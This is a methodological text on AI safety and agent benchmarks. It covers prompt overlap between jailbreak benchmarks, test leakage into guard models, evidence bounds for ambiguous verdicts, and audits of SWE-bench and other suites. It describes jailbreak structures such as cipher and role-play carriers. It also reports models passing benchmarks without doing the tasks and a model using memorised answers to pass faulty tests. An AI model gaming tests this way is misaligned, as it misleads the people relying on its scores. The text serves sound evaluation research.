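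FUSE's average harm score could also depend on whether each query or each group counts once. ProtocolQA supplies 33% of the queries but would account for only 17% if each group counted once. The average would therefore shift if models give more or less dangerous answers to protocol questions than to questions from the other three sources.

Removing duplicates is not always an improvement. If real attackers ask about bombs far more often than about forgery, a score that estimates harm in actual use should give bombs more weight. That weight should come from usage data rather than from how many similar prompts a language model happened to write.

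### Prompts shared between benchmarks

Many benchmarks reuse prompts from the same few sources, so showing that a model is safe on three benchmarks may not provide three independent pieces of evidence. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 18 came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench or a related competition, and 55 were new.

StrongREJECT also contains AdvBench prompts. Souly and colleagues put the share at 10% in their main text, but their breakdown by source lists 25 of 313 prompts, or 8%. They wrote 221 of the other prompts themselves and took the rest from six more sources.

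When researchers average results across prompt libraries, prompts that appear in more than one library can receive disproportionate weight. *DARWIN* (2026), a study of a guard model, averages results over nine equally weighted libraries of harmful prompts, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. In an equally weighted average of a 510-prompt benchmark and a 100-prompt one, a prompt in both counts about six times as much as a prompt only in the larger one.

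A small overlap between otherwise unrelated sets of prompts causes only a weak correlation between the chance errors of two benchmark scores. The correlation is the number of shared prompts divided by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the benchmarks. If all 27 borrowed prompts in JailbreakBench were among HarmBench's 510, the correlation would be only 0.12. Results may be more strongly related when benchmarks cover the same topics in the same style.

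Source tracing is especially useful when researchers describe a test set as new. *Chain of Risk* built its main pool from seven libraries, including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and used AdvBench in a separate set meant to represent unfamiliar prompts. Up to 43 AdvBench prompts could have entered the main pool through those two libraries. The paper applied the same deduplication procedure to both sets, but cleaning each set separately would leave prompts that appear once in each. The possible overlap is at most 8% of AdvBench, so it could not account for a large result. A team can prevent such overlap by also removing matches between the two sets.

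### Test material used to build a defense or grader

Reusing test prompts during development is more serious than counting them twice, because a guard model that has seen the prompts may recognise them without having learned to recognise harm in general. Adding more prompts from the same source won't reveal this.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a classifier has trained on prompts from the same source as its test prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets, totaling 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart using a language model's internal activity. An ordinary random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training set and the test set. Fomin compared this with a *split by source*, which holds out one dataset for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this for each dataset.

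On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time with random splits, but only 91.2% of the time with splits by source. On six datasets with official test sets, its accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower when it had not trained on the dataset being tested.

This effect can occur without exact copies. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. The drop does not measure overlap alone, because a new dataset may also contain kinds of attack that are harder to detect. Pooling scores from separately trained classifiers could also lower the combined figure if their scales differ, but that would not explain the drops in accuracy on individual datasets.

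Splitting training and test data by source works only if the sources are distinct. Fomin merged two datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both used identical system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for a password-guarding game. Training the classifier on Mosscap and testing it on Gandalf would have tested it on material similar to its training data.

Graders can also have an advantage on prompts they were trained on. Souly and colleagues trained the small, downloadable version of their grader on about 4,000 answers to StrongREJECT's own prompts and 11,000 answers from HarmBench's researchers. They kept the material from their human evaluation out of the training data, which protects their published accuracy figures. But a team that uses this grader on StrongREJECT or HarmBench can't assume it will be equally accurate on new requests. This applies to *A Coin Flip for Safety*,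 which used the grader on answers to HarmBench requests.

A tested model may also have helped to build the attacks. Maple and colleagues intended to exclude such models, but discovered after running the benchmark that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models tested, had helped to generate the prompts for one attack. They kept both the model and the attack, and calculated how much the overlap could have raised the model's unsafe rate. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share R of the attack prompts, removing one of 11 equally weighted attacks can lower that share by at most (1 − R)/10. For an unsafe rate of 30%, the limit is 7 percentage points. They report that a change within this limit would not alter the model's grade.

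That limit does not address a second problem. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of three models the team used to compare settings for each attack, and it kept the most successful ones. The attacks may therefore suit this model unusually well, and removing one attack would not correct for that. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may overstate how much the model's safety degrades. Before the next version runs, they plan to compare the list of tested models with a record of every model used in attacks or grading.

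### One technique under several names

There is much less evidence about duplicate methods than about duplicate prompts, and most of it comes from classifications rather than measurements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, finds that most methods since 2023 fall into three classes and that many reuse fixed patterns. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published attacks into working code, notes that researchers often publish attacks as small variants of a prompt or program. Neither finding shows how many differently named methods are effectively the same.

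Method names are a poor guide to overlap because they may describe different parts of an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* separates the *search strategy*, which generates and selects candidate prompts, from the *carrier strategy*, which disguises the harmful request. Two methods can search differently and arrive at the same role-play, or use the same search to produce different disguises.

Another paper titled *SoK* (2026) presents PIAtlas, a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, and maps labels from other classifications to its own. One label that covers rare languages and text encodings corresponds to three techniques in PIAtlas. The label for automated attacks has no equivalent, because it describes a way of searching for prompts, not what the prompts contain. Different methods can also share a name. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) cites two attacks called AutoDAN,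 by different researchers.

A method library can overrepresent one type of method even when every method in it is distinct. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers to disguise the text, so an average over all 28 mostly measures resistance to ciphers. If results for the cipher attacks had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and results for the other nine were uncorrelated with them and with each other, the average would carry about as much information as one over four independent methods. The correlation is invented, but the example shows why the claim that a model resists 28 attacks can be much weaker than it sounds.

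Fixed jailbreak templates are easier to compare because their text stays the same apart from the harmful request a user inserts. Piet and colleagues combined templates from two collections, JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub, to study how jailbreaks change over time. After removing 50 JailbreakHub entries that had come from JailbreakChat, they compared the first 150 characters of each remaining entry with the 76 JailbreakChat templates and treated a match as another copy of the same jailbreak.

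They removed 18 of these matches because their dates conflicted with the timeline for the original. The total number of matches was probably higher, since matches with consistent dates stayed in the dataset. Comparing only the opening is quick, but it misses a template with a new first sentence and can wrongly match two different templates that begin alike.

Even after this cleaning, the dataset contains far fewer methods than prompts. Its 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts pair harmful requests with 74 templates, about 40 prompts per template. If every template had the same number of prompts and ρ were 0.5, the 3,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 144 independent prompts. Because the harmful requests are all different, a search for duplicate requests would find none.

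The same templates also recur from month to month. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and retrained it weekly on its own verdicts. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. They then tested it on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset, GCG and an AutoDAN attack. Among prompts that had produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. The 99.7% result supports the claim that the detector can follow gradual changes in familiar jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the detector can catch new techniques.

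A team that suspects two methods are the same can apply both to the same requests, remove the harmful request from each resulting prompt and compare what remains. Piet and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for a similar separation step, which succeeded in 95% of cases. The team should also compare which requests each method succeeds on, allowing for some requests being easier for any method. If the prompts look alike and the successes coincide, the two methods should count as one method in the average.

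MLCommons assigns each attack to whichever of 17 mechanisms it relies on most, so no attack counts towards several categories. Two attacks can still share a mechanism, and an attack that combines role-play with a cipher is labelled with only one of them.

### Hidden test sets and outside checking

Splitting a public benchmark by source can't protect it once developers have trained on all its sources. A hidden test set makes such training much harder. AILuminate, MLCommons' main safety benchmark, divides its more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official set.

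MLCommons hides only part of its October 2026 jailbreak benchmark. The 264 original requests come from the public practice set, so developers could already have trained their models on them. MLCommons withholds the choice of attacks, the resulting prompts, the code, and the judges' identities, prompts and thresholds. It publishes the scoring rules and the measured error rates.

Training on the public requests could make a model appear less resilient than an otherwise identical model that had never seen them. The benchmark's main figure is the *resilience gap*, the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share under attack. Across all models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model that had memorised refusals to the plain requests would answer more of them safely, and its gap would widen if the memorisation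 didn't also help it under attack.

Secrecy also limits which models MLCommons can test. Sending hidden prompts to a company's servers could reveal them, which is one reason the first version covers only models with downloadable weights.

Outside researchers are the worst affected because they can't run most of the checks in this section. They can't tell whether two of the 11 attacks use the same technique, how many attack prompts come from each request, or whether the prompts resemble a defense's training data. They have to rely on MLCommons' account, as they did for the overlap involving Qwen2.5-7B.

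MLCommons offers authorised auditors and trusted researchers controlled access to the full records. So far, this has included a review of the attack code by a member organisation, which is weaker evidence than one from outside the consortium. JailbreakBench instead publishes its attack prompts, so anyone can search them for duplicates, but any developer can also train on them.

A benchmark with hidden prompts can still publish, without revealing a working attack, the number of prompts in each group, their sources, their highest similarity to public libraries and confidence intervals from grouped resampling. An outside auditor with access to the prompts could confirm the figures.

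## Reporting bounds when some results are ambiguous

Even after a team repairs its harness and checks its judge against people, some results may have no settled verdict, like the answers that the raters for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* couldn't clearly label. An *ambiguous flag* is one where the rules or the stored evidence don't determine whether the flag is right. Unflagged answers can be ambiguous too.

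In the invented jailbreak test, the success rate was 6% or 10%, depending on whether the code counted eight missing verdicts as harmless or harmful. An *evidence bound* reports both figures, so the result is "6% to 10%".

### Three causes of an undecided case

| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The harness didn't save the account balance after an agent's payment | Another record, such as the payment server's log |
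| Unclear rule | An answer lists ingredients for a weapon but no quantities, and the rules don't cover partial instructions | A clearer rule |
| No defined answer | The test asks whether the agent obeyed the user's reply, but the user never replied | Nothing, unless the team asks a different question |

Missing evidence matters only if it could change the verdict. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether merchants' websites give AI shopping agents enough information to follow a buyer's instructions. One resort's page omitted tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether a stay would fit the budget. But the cancellation policy violated the buyer's conditions, so the agent could still reject the offer. Similarly, an agent that has leaked a password fails a safety test even if the log of its payments is missing.

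The same benchmark distinguishes pages that someone read and found insufficient from pages that nobody could read. A missing judge verdict is more like an unread page, because a person can still read the answer and may find it easy to label.

Rules are often unclear about how to weigh one criterion against another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in under 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria, and the rubric doesn't rank the criteria, so either answer could win. (People also disagree about whether tasks are sound, as they have over SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark.)

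LLM judges often hide such cases by picking a winner. Pan and colleagues gave six judges the results of two answers on five criteria, and told them to return "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, meaning each answer was better on at least one. The judges made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. With reasoning switched on, three models made only two such errors in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1 Sol read the answers themselves and had no rule for trade-offs, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

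A team that counts only the cases its judge calls undecided may report bounds that are too narrow. It can test for this by giving the judge cases whose correct verdict is known to be "undecided".

The third, rarer cause is that what the agent was required to do was never determined. *AGENTEVAL* (Ruiqi Gao, 2026) describes a system for assessing agents that change data through tools. In some of its tasks, the agent has to ask a document's owner for instructions, and the reply determines what it must do next. In five runs, the agent asked but never received a reply, so whether it met its obligations has no answer, even with complete logs.

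### From counts to a bound

Suppose a team has N runs. The evidence shows that P of them were unsafe, leaves U undecided and shows that the rest were safe. If k of the undecided runs were in fact unsafe, the true rate is (P + k)/N. The team doesn't know k, but it must lie between 0 and U, so:

P/N ≤ true rate ≤ (P + U)/N

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is U/N, the undecided share of the runs. In a capability test, P counts established passes instead. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues trace the method to *partial identification*, a branch of statistics for working out which values remain possible when some outcomes are missing.

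Many teams drop the undecided runs and report P/(N − U). That figure always lies within the bound, but it is correct only if the undecided runs were unsafe as often as the others. This may not hold, because an agent that crashes halfway through a payment, for example, may be more likely both to cause harm and to leave an incomplete record.

In an invented comparison, two models each complete 200 runs of a safety test.

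| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 30 |
| Safe | 164 | 168 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 2 |
| Unsafe rate without ambiguous runs | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| Evidence bound | 10% to 18% | 15% to 16% |

Dropping the ambiguous runs makes A look clearly safer than B. The bounds don't establish which is safer, because A's unsafe rate could be as high as 18% while B's could be as low as 15%. If the team counted every ambiguous run as unsafe, B would look safer.

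Reviewing A's 16 ambiguous runs could settle whether A or B is safer in this test. If at most 9 are unsafe, A has at most 29 unsafe runs (14.5%), fewer than the 30 B already has, so A is safer. If 13 or more are unsafe, A has at least 33, more than B's maximum of 32, so B is safer. If 10 to 12 are unsafe, the order depends on B's two ambiguous runs.

The reviewers may not need to settle all 16. Once they have found seven safe ones, at most nine can be unsafe, so they can stop. Starting with B's two runs would be less useful, because A's range extends beyond B's in both directions.

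All 18 ambiguous runs might also depend on one question, such as whether partial instructions count as harmful. One ruling would then settle them all, and the result would be either 10% against 15% or 18% against 16%. The team would need to decide on the rule, and reviewing each run separately would not help.

### Five benchmarks checked against their own records

In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) calculated evidence bounds for five public agent benchmarks without changing the tasks, agents or graders. They compared the stored records for each case with a checklist based on the benchmark's own claim of success. They labeled a run "Evidence Pass" if the records supported the claim, "Evidence Fail" if the records contradicted it and "Unknown" if the records were insufficient. A conflict is a disagreement between the evidence and the benchmark's verdict.

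| Benchmark | Reported score | Evidence bound | Unknown | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| AgentDojo (useful work under attack) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| tau3-retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 2 |
| AppWorld (connected apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0 |

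AndroidWorld has the widest bound, mainly because the records often don't show the phone's state after the task. The sample was limited to 41 tasks and two agents to keep costs down. Judging from the percentages, the benchmark reported 50 successes in 82 runs, while the records confirm 13 successes and 28 failures and leave 41 runs undecided. The reported 61.0% success rate could still be right, but the records alone confirm success in only 15.9% of runs.

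The result for tau3-retail has a different explanation. Its records are sufficient to classify nearly every run as a success or failure, yet the reported score is six points above the upper bound. Missing evidence can't explain this gap, because the upper bound already counts every undecided run as a success. The grader must have passed runs that the evidence shows to be failures. According to Gao and Zhou, the grader can accept runs in which a required action failed or the data ended up inconsistent.

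The percentages are consistent with a total of 300 runs. The grader passed 231, while the evidence supported passing 212 and left one undecided. If the 24 conflicts include errors in both directions, these totals imply that the grader wrongly passed 21 runs and wrongly failed three.

Many AgentDojo runs lack a record of the final state, and some of its checks leave out requirements in the task's text. These incomplete checks put the reported score just above the upper bound. MiniWoB's reported score is also slightly too high, apparently because its grader wrongly passed two runs.

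If the checklist review is right, a reported score outside the bound means some verdicts are wrong. Some verdicts may still be wrong when the score is inside the bound, as with AndroidWorld, which has two conflicts. Even AppWorld's perfect match shows only that the records support the benchmark's own definition of success, and Gao and Zhou note that stricter checks still reveal blind spots in its grader.

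### When the range is a bound on the true rate

The formula produces a range for any set of counts, but the range doesn't always contain a true rate. Ruiqi Gao gives two conditions:

1. Every run must have a definite yes-or-no outcome, even if nobody knows it.
2. Every established label must be correct.

If the undecided outcomes can also vary independently, both ends of the range are possible. Otherwise, the true rate still lies within the range, but some values in it may be impossible. For example, if one ruling would settle all of model A's ambiguous runs, its rate must be 10% or 18%.

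One of Ruiqi Gao's experiments meets both conditions. Agents handled 192 requests that included a product return, and a complete check found that they had carried out the return correctly in 187 cases (97.4%). Gao then withheld evidence from copies of 96 records. The remaining records established 92 successes, which gives a bound of 47.9% to 97.9%. The true rate falls within the bound, just below the upper limit, because nearly all the hidden outcomes were successes.

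Without an "undecided" label, a checker can count missing evidence as failure. In the same study, when the required fields were missing from copies of all 192 records, the basic checker marked every copy as a failure, which would give a success rate of 0%. A version that first checked whether the evidence was complete marked them all as unknown. In a safety test, a checker that looks for signs of harm could make the opposite mistake and count every incomplete record as harmless.

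A second experiment fails the first condition. Of 30 completed runs, the agent met its obligations in 23 and violated them in two. The other five had no defined answer because the agent never received a reply. The formula gives 76.7% to 93.3%, but the five runs have no hidden outcomes that better records could reveal, so the range describes only how many labels are unresolved. The team should report the three counts, or ask a question that has an answer in every run. All five runs failed a simpler check of whether the agent achieved the final goal, so the success rate on that question was 23 of 30.

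Reports also need an explicit rule for which runs to include in the denominator. The 30 runs exclude two that stopped early because of a technical conflict. Counting those two as undecided would widen the range to 71.9–93.8%.

The second condition is hard to meet when an LLM judge supplies the labels, because the judge can be wrong about cases that look clear. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) describes how a team that knows at least a range for the judge's sensitivity and specificity can convert that into a range for the true rate.

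### Estimating the bound from a reviewed sample

With 10,000 answers, a team can't have people check each one for ambiguity. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) solve this by reviewing a random sample in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They call the results *ambiguity-aware bounds*.

Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 answers, or 6.0%. Experts review a random sample of 500 from the 10,000 and decide that 20 are ambiguous. The judge had flagged 12 of those 20. This suggests that about 2.4% of all answers are ambiguous and flagged, and about 1.6% are ambiguous and unflagged.

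- The lower end counts every ambiguous answer as harmless: 6.0% − 2.4% = 3.6%.
- The upper end counts every ambiguous answer as harmful: 6.0% + 1.6% = 7.6%.

Disagreement between models can make the estimate more precise. The team has several LLMs grade all 10,000 answers, uses their disagreement as a first guess at which answers are ambiguous, and corrects the guess with the reviewed sample:

ambiguous share = guess for all answers + (reviewers' share − guess for the sample)

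If the models disagree on 5.0% of all answers and 5.6% of the sample, and the reviewers find 4.0% of the sample ambiguous, the corrected share is 5.0% + (4.0% − 5.6%), or 3.4%. Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of correction. The full method applies it to each end of the bound.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether disagreement is a useful guide by having 13 LLMs and three people label texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed much more on texts that also divided the people. For two of the studies, subject experts also labelled 40 texts. These experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed most.

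Reviewers should call a case ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second reasonable verdict. Calling too many cases ambiguous makes the bound wider than necessary, but overlooking ambiguous cases may make it exclude the true range. The basic method also assumes that labels for unambiguous cases are correct. In an extended version, reviewers also correct those labels in the sample.

In a reanalysis of speeches at the United Nations, the three researchers reviewed 200 passages to decide whether each presented climate change as a security issue, and found 24 ambiguous. One passage described climate change as a grave threat to human survival but didn't mention the Security Council, which the original definition seemed to require. The original study had estimated how use of this language differed between groups of countries. Different reasonable labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse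 the sign of an estimated difference. Two standard methods gave much more precise results, but only because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

### Why a bound is not a confidence interval

Model A's bound of 10% to 18% reflects the undecided results among the team's 200 runs, while a confidence interval describes how much the result might change with another 200 runs. More runs narrow the confidence interval, but they don't narrow the bound if the same share of them is undecided.

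If the bound's conditions hold, the unsafe rate in these runs is certainly inside it. Nothing in the calculation makes one value within the bound more likely than another, so the midpoint of 14% is not a best estimate.

To make a claim about future runs, the team also has to account for sampling error. A simple method is to calculate a 95% confidence interval around each bound, then report the lowest and highest limits of the two intervals.

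| Model A | 200 runs | 2,000 runs with the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence bound | 10% to 18% | 10% to 18% |
| 95% interval around the lower end | 6.6% to 14.9% | 8.8% to 11.4% |
| 95% interval around the upper end | 13.3% to 23.9% | 16.4% to 19.7% |
| Combined range | 6.6% to 23.9% | 8.8% to 19.7% |

The combined range contains the long-run rate at least about 95% of the time if the runs are independent. If the prompts are related, the team can resample them in groups, keeping each run's "undecided" label. The team calculates both ends of the bound for each resample, then takes the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

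This also limits what the team can prove by reviewing model A. Suppose the reviewers find that all of both models' ambiguous runs were safe. The rates are then exactly 10% and 15%, so A was safer in this test. But with 200 independent runs per model, the 95% interval for the difference extends from 11.5 points in A's favour to 1.5 points in B's, so the team could not yet claim that A would be safer in a new test.

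A bound estimated from a sample also has sampling error. In the United Nations example, 24 ambiguous passages in a sample of 200 imply that about 8% to 17% of all the passages are ambiguous.

### Whether wide bounds are useless

AndroidWorld's range is wide because records are missing, and publishing only the 61.0% would not replace them. Even this wide range shows that the agents failed in at least 34% of the runs, though the records don't establish that they succeeded in more than half.

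The decision determines how narrow a bound has to be. Model A's combined range of 6.6% to 23.9% is wide, but A would pass a limit of 25% and fail a limit of 5% however the ambiguous runs were resolved. With a limit of 15%, the team would need to review the ambiguous runs or collect more data.

The team can also report what would have to be true for the ranking to change. Model A can be less safe than B in this test only if at least 11 of its 16 ambiguous runs (69%) were unsafe, whereas 11% of its decided runs were unsafe. Readers who know why the runs were ambiguous can judge how likely that is.

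A team can report narrower bounds if it makes additional assumptions and states them. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used LLM measurements to infer more about missing outcomes, which narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average in a partly simulated customer-service dataset. Such methods usually assume that, among cases with the same true outcome, the measurement is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. This assumption could fail if, for example, long and confusing conversations both mislead the LLM and leave incomplete records.

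When a bound is too wide to support a ranking, it is better not to publish one. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues set a minimum share of evidence for ranking a merchant, and only 115 of 330 merchants reached it. Close rankings on established leaderboards may deserve similar caution. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

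A method that often declines to decide can look more accurate than it is, because it answers only the easy questions. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) therefore reports the share of comparisons left open. Its tool compares two agents before a benchmark run is complete. It can decide whether one is better by a required margin, request more tasks or abstain. In replays of finished benchmark runs, the tool met the paper's targets for errors and open comparisons after 15% to 25% of the tasks on three benchmarks. It needed 90% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and on the smaller SWE-bench Lite it still left too many comparisons open at 95%.

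Bounds become uninformative when most cases are ambiguous, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. The team then has to improve its records or rules before the score can be useful.

### Narrowing the bound

Better logs help when results are ambiguous because evidence is missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) removed the screenshots from the records that two LLM judges used to review agents' runs. This changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's, and roughly halved the number of wrongly failed runs that each judge detected. The study recommends that benchmarks release the agent's actions and observations, screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and changes of state. The team has to plan this logging before the test, because it often can't recover the state of a phone or database afterwards.

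Clearer rules help when people can reasonably read the same evidence in different ways. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their 14 studies, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the raters, but two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

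The team should fix its rules, including any evidence checklist, before it sees how they affect the models' scores. In the invented comparison, counting partial instructions as harmless would favour model A and counting them as harmful would favour model B, so a team that chose the rule after seeing the counts could decide which model came out ahead. Rules written in advance will sometimes miss a case. The team can then add to them, but it should state the change, apply it to every model and also publish the bound from before the change.

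Adding a rule to settle more cases can also make the verdicts less accurate. Pan and colleagues analysed human ratings of pairs of AI answers. Their strict rule declared a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Adding limits on how much each criterion could count decided another 2.5% of the pairs. The raters' overall preference contradicted the verdict in 3.9% of those additional pairs, compared with 0.9% of the pairs that the strict rule decided.

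A second review is most useful for cases that could change the conclusion, such as model A's 16 ambiguous runs. The second reviewer shouldn't know which model produced the output or what the first reviewer decided, and should be allowed to answer "undecided". If reviewers who have read all the evidence still disagree for good reasons, the case should stay in U, because a majority vote can't make one answer correct when the rules support two.

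## Audits of benchmarks already in use

Most teams download a published benchmark, run a model on it and report the score. An audit checks whether such a benchmark measures what its users think it does.

The auditor reads the tasks, runs the grader on the reference solutions and inspects the logs of past runs. For each failure, the auditor works out whether the model did poor work, the task was impossible or the grader rejected good work. The auditor checks passes just as closely, because a weak test can accept bad work.

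Shao, Chen and colleagues audited agent benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) using four records of each run: the task's specification, the log of the agent's actions, the work it submitted and the grader's output. With these records, an auditor can trace a verdict back to what the agent did, which is not possible from the score alone.

### Task validity and outcome validity

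*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two conditions for trusting an agent's score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it solved the task.

| Condition | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
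|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A shortcut replaces the skill | The task asks for a battery reading on a machine with no battery |
| Outcome validity | The tests accept an incomplete repair | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions |

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some items cover the tasks, such as whether the harness clears old data between them and whether an automatic solver can complete them. Others cover the grader. For example, a grader that searches for "Paris" has to reject "not Paris". A third group covers how the benchmark reports its results.

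Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the problems it revealed. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. KernelBench, whose official check also missed many planted faults, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Using the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overstatement of agents' performance by 33 points. Like Shao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could pass several benchmarks without doing the tasks.

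"Seven of ten" is the number of benchmarks with at least one flaw of a given kind, so it doesn't mean that 70% of tasks or scores are wrong. A single flaw may affect nearly every task or only a few.

### Language models as auditors

Checking hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, and human reviewers miss errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings together. The model looks for contradictions between them and reports each one with supporting evidence.

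In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, one task's instruction contradicted its grading script. The instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the script searched for the drugs' names, so a model that followed the instruction would have failed. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks without catching this.

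BenchGuard found 12 defects in the benchmark's 102 tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. That result can't show how many defects BenchGuard missed, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a better test of BenchGuard because experts had independently reviewed 50 of the benchmark's tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 problems. Together, five models running BenchGuard identified 20 of these problems exactly and three partly. The best single model identified 13 exactly, so a team that uses only one model may miss nearly half of the problems that experts would find.

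It is harder to determine how often BenchGuard's reports were right. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including repeats, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues reviewed these and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, covering five distinct problems. The rest were mostly warnings about scoring, debatable scientific choices and minor clarifications. Even if those 24 and every full or partial match were correct, only about 35% of the findings pointed to a likely defect.

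The experts' list was incomplete and some partial matches may be wrong, so that 35% is not the tool's precision. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models reported this problem, which was not on the experts' list.

The full audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15, and a person sorted the unmatched findings in less than an hour. When an audit takes so little money and time, a tool with many false alarms is still useful for finding problems, as long as nobody publishes its raw count as a defect rate. On ProgramBench, for example, the tool reported 114 likely problems across 45 of 200 tasks, but this total is preliminary because the maintainers have confirmed only some of them.

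### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real bugs in open-source software and grades each repair with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

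The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

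The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited problems that were faulty, though The Decoder reported it as a share of all the benchmark's tasks. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used its memory of a later version of the software to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not state. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce repairs or task details from memory for at least some problems. A faulty test can therefore pass a model that has seen the answer and fail one that works out a valid repair.

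OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because the company's own checks had found less memorisation there. Those checks did not establish that the benchmark's tests were sound. OpenAI later audited the tests and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first checked the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and selected suspicious tasks for two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task.

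| | Tasks | Share of all 731 tasks | Share of the 286 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the filter | 286 | 39.1% | 100% |
| Broken, according to the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 69.9% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87.1% |

These flaws matter for safety because OpenAI uses such scores in deployment decisions. A hypothetical company might require extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 70% of a set of coding tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and 15 of the tasks it failed were impossible, it scores below the limit even though it solved 71% of the 85 possible tasks.

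### Checking the auditors

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro covered the same 286 tasks, but one called 49 more tasks broken than the other did. OpenAI reports a 74% overlap between the reviews, which measures how often the engineers' judgments overlapped with the flaw categories that the agent review had assigned. It does not measure how often the two reviews agreed that a task was broken.

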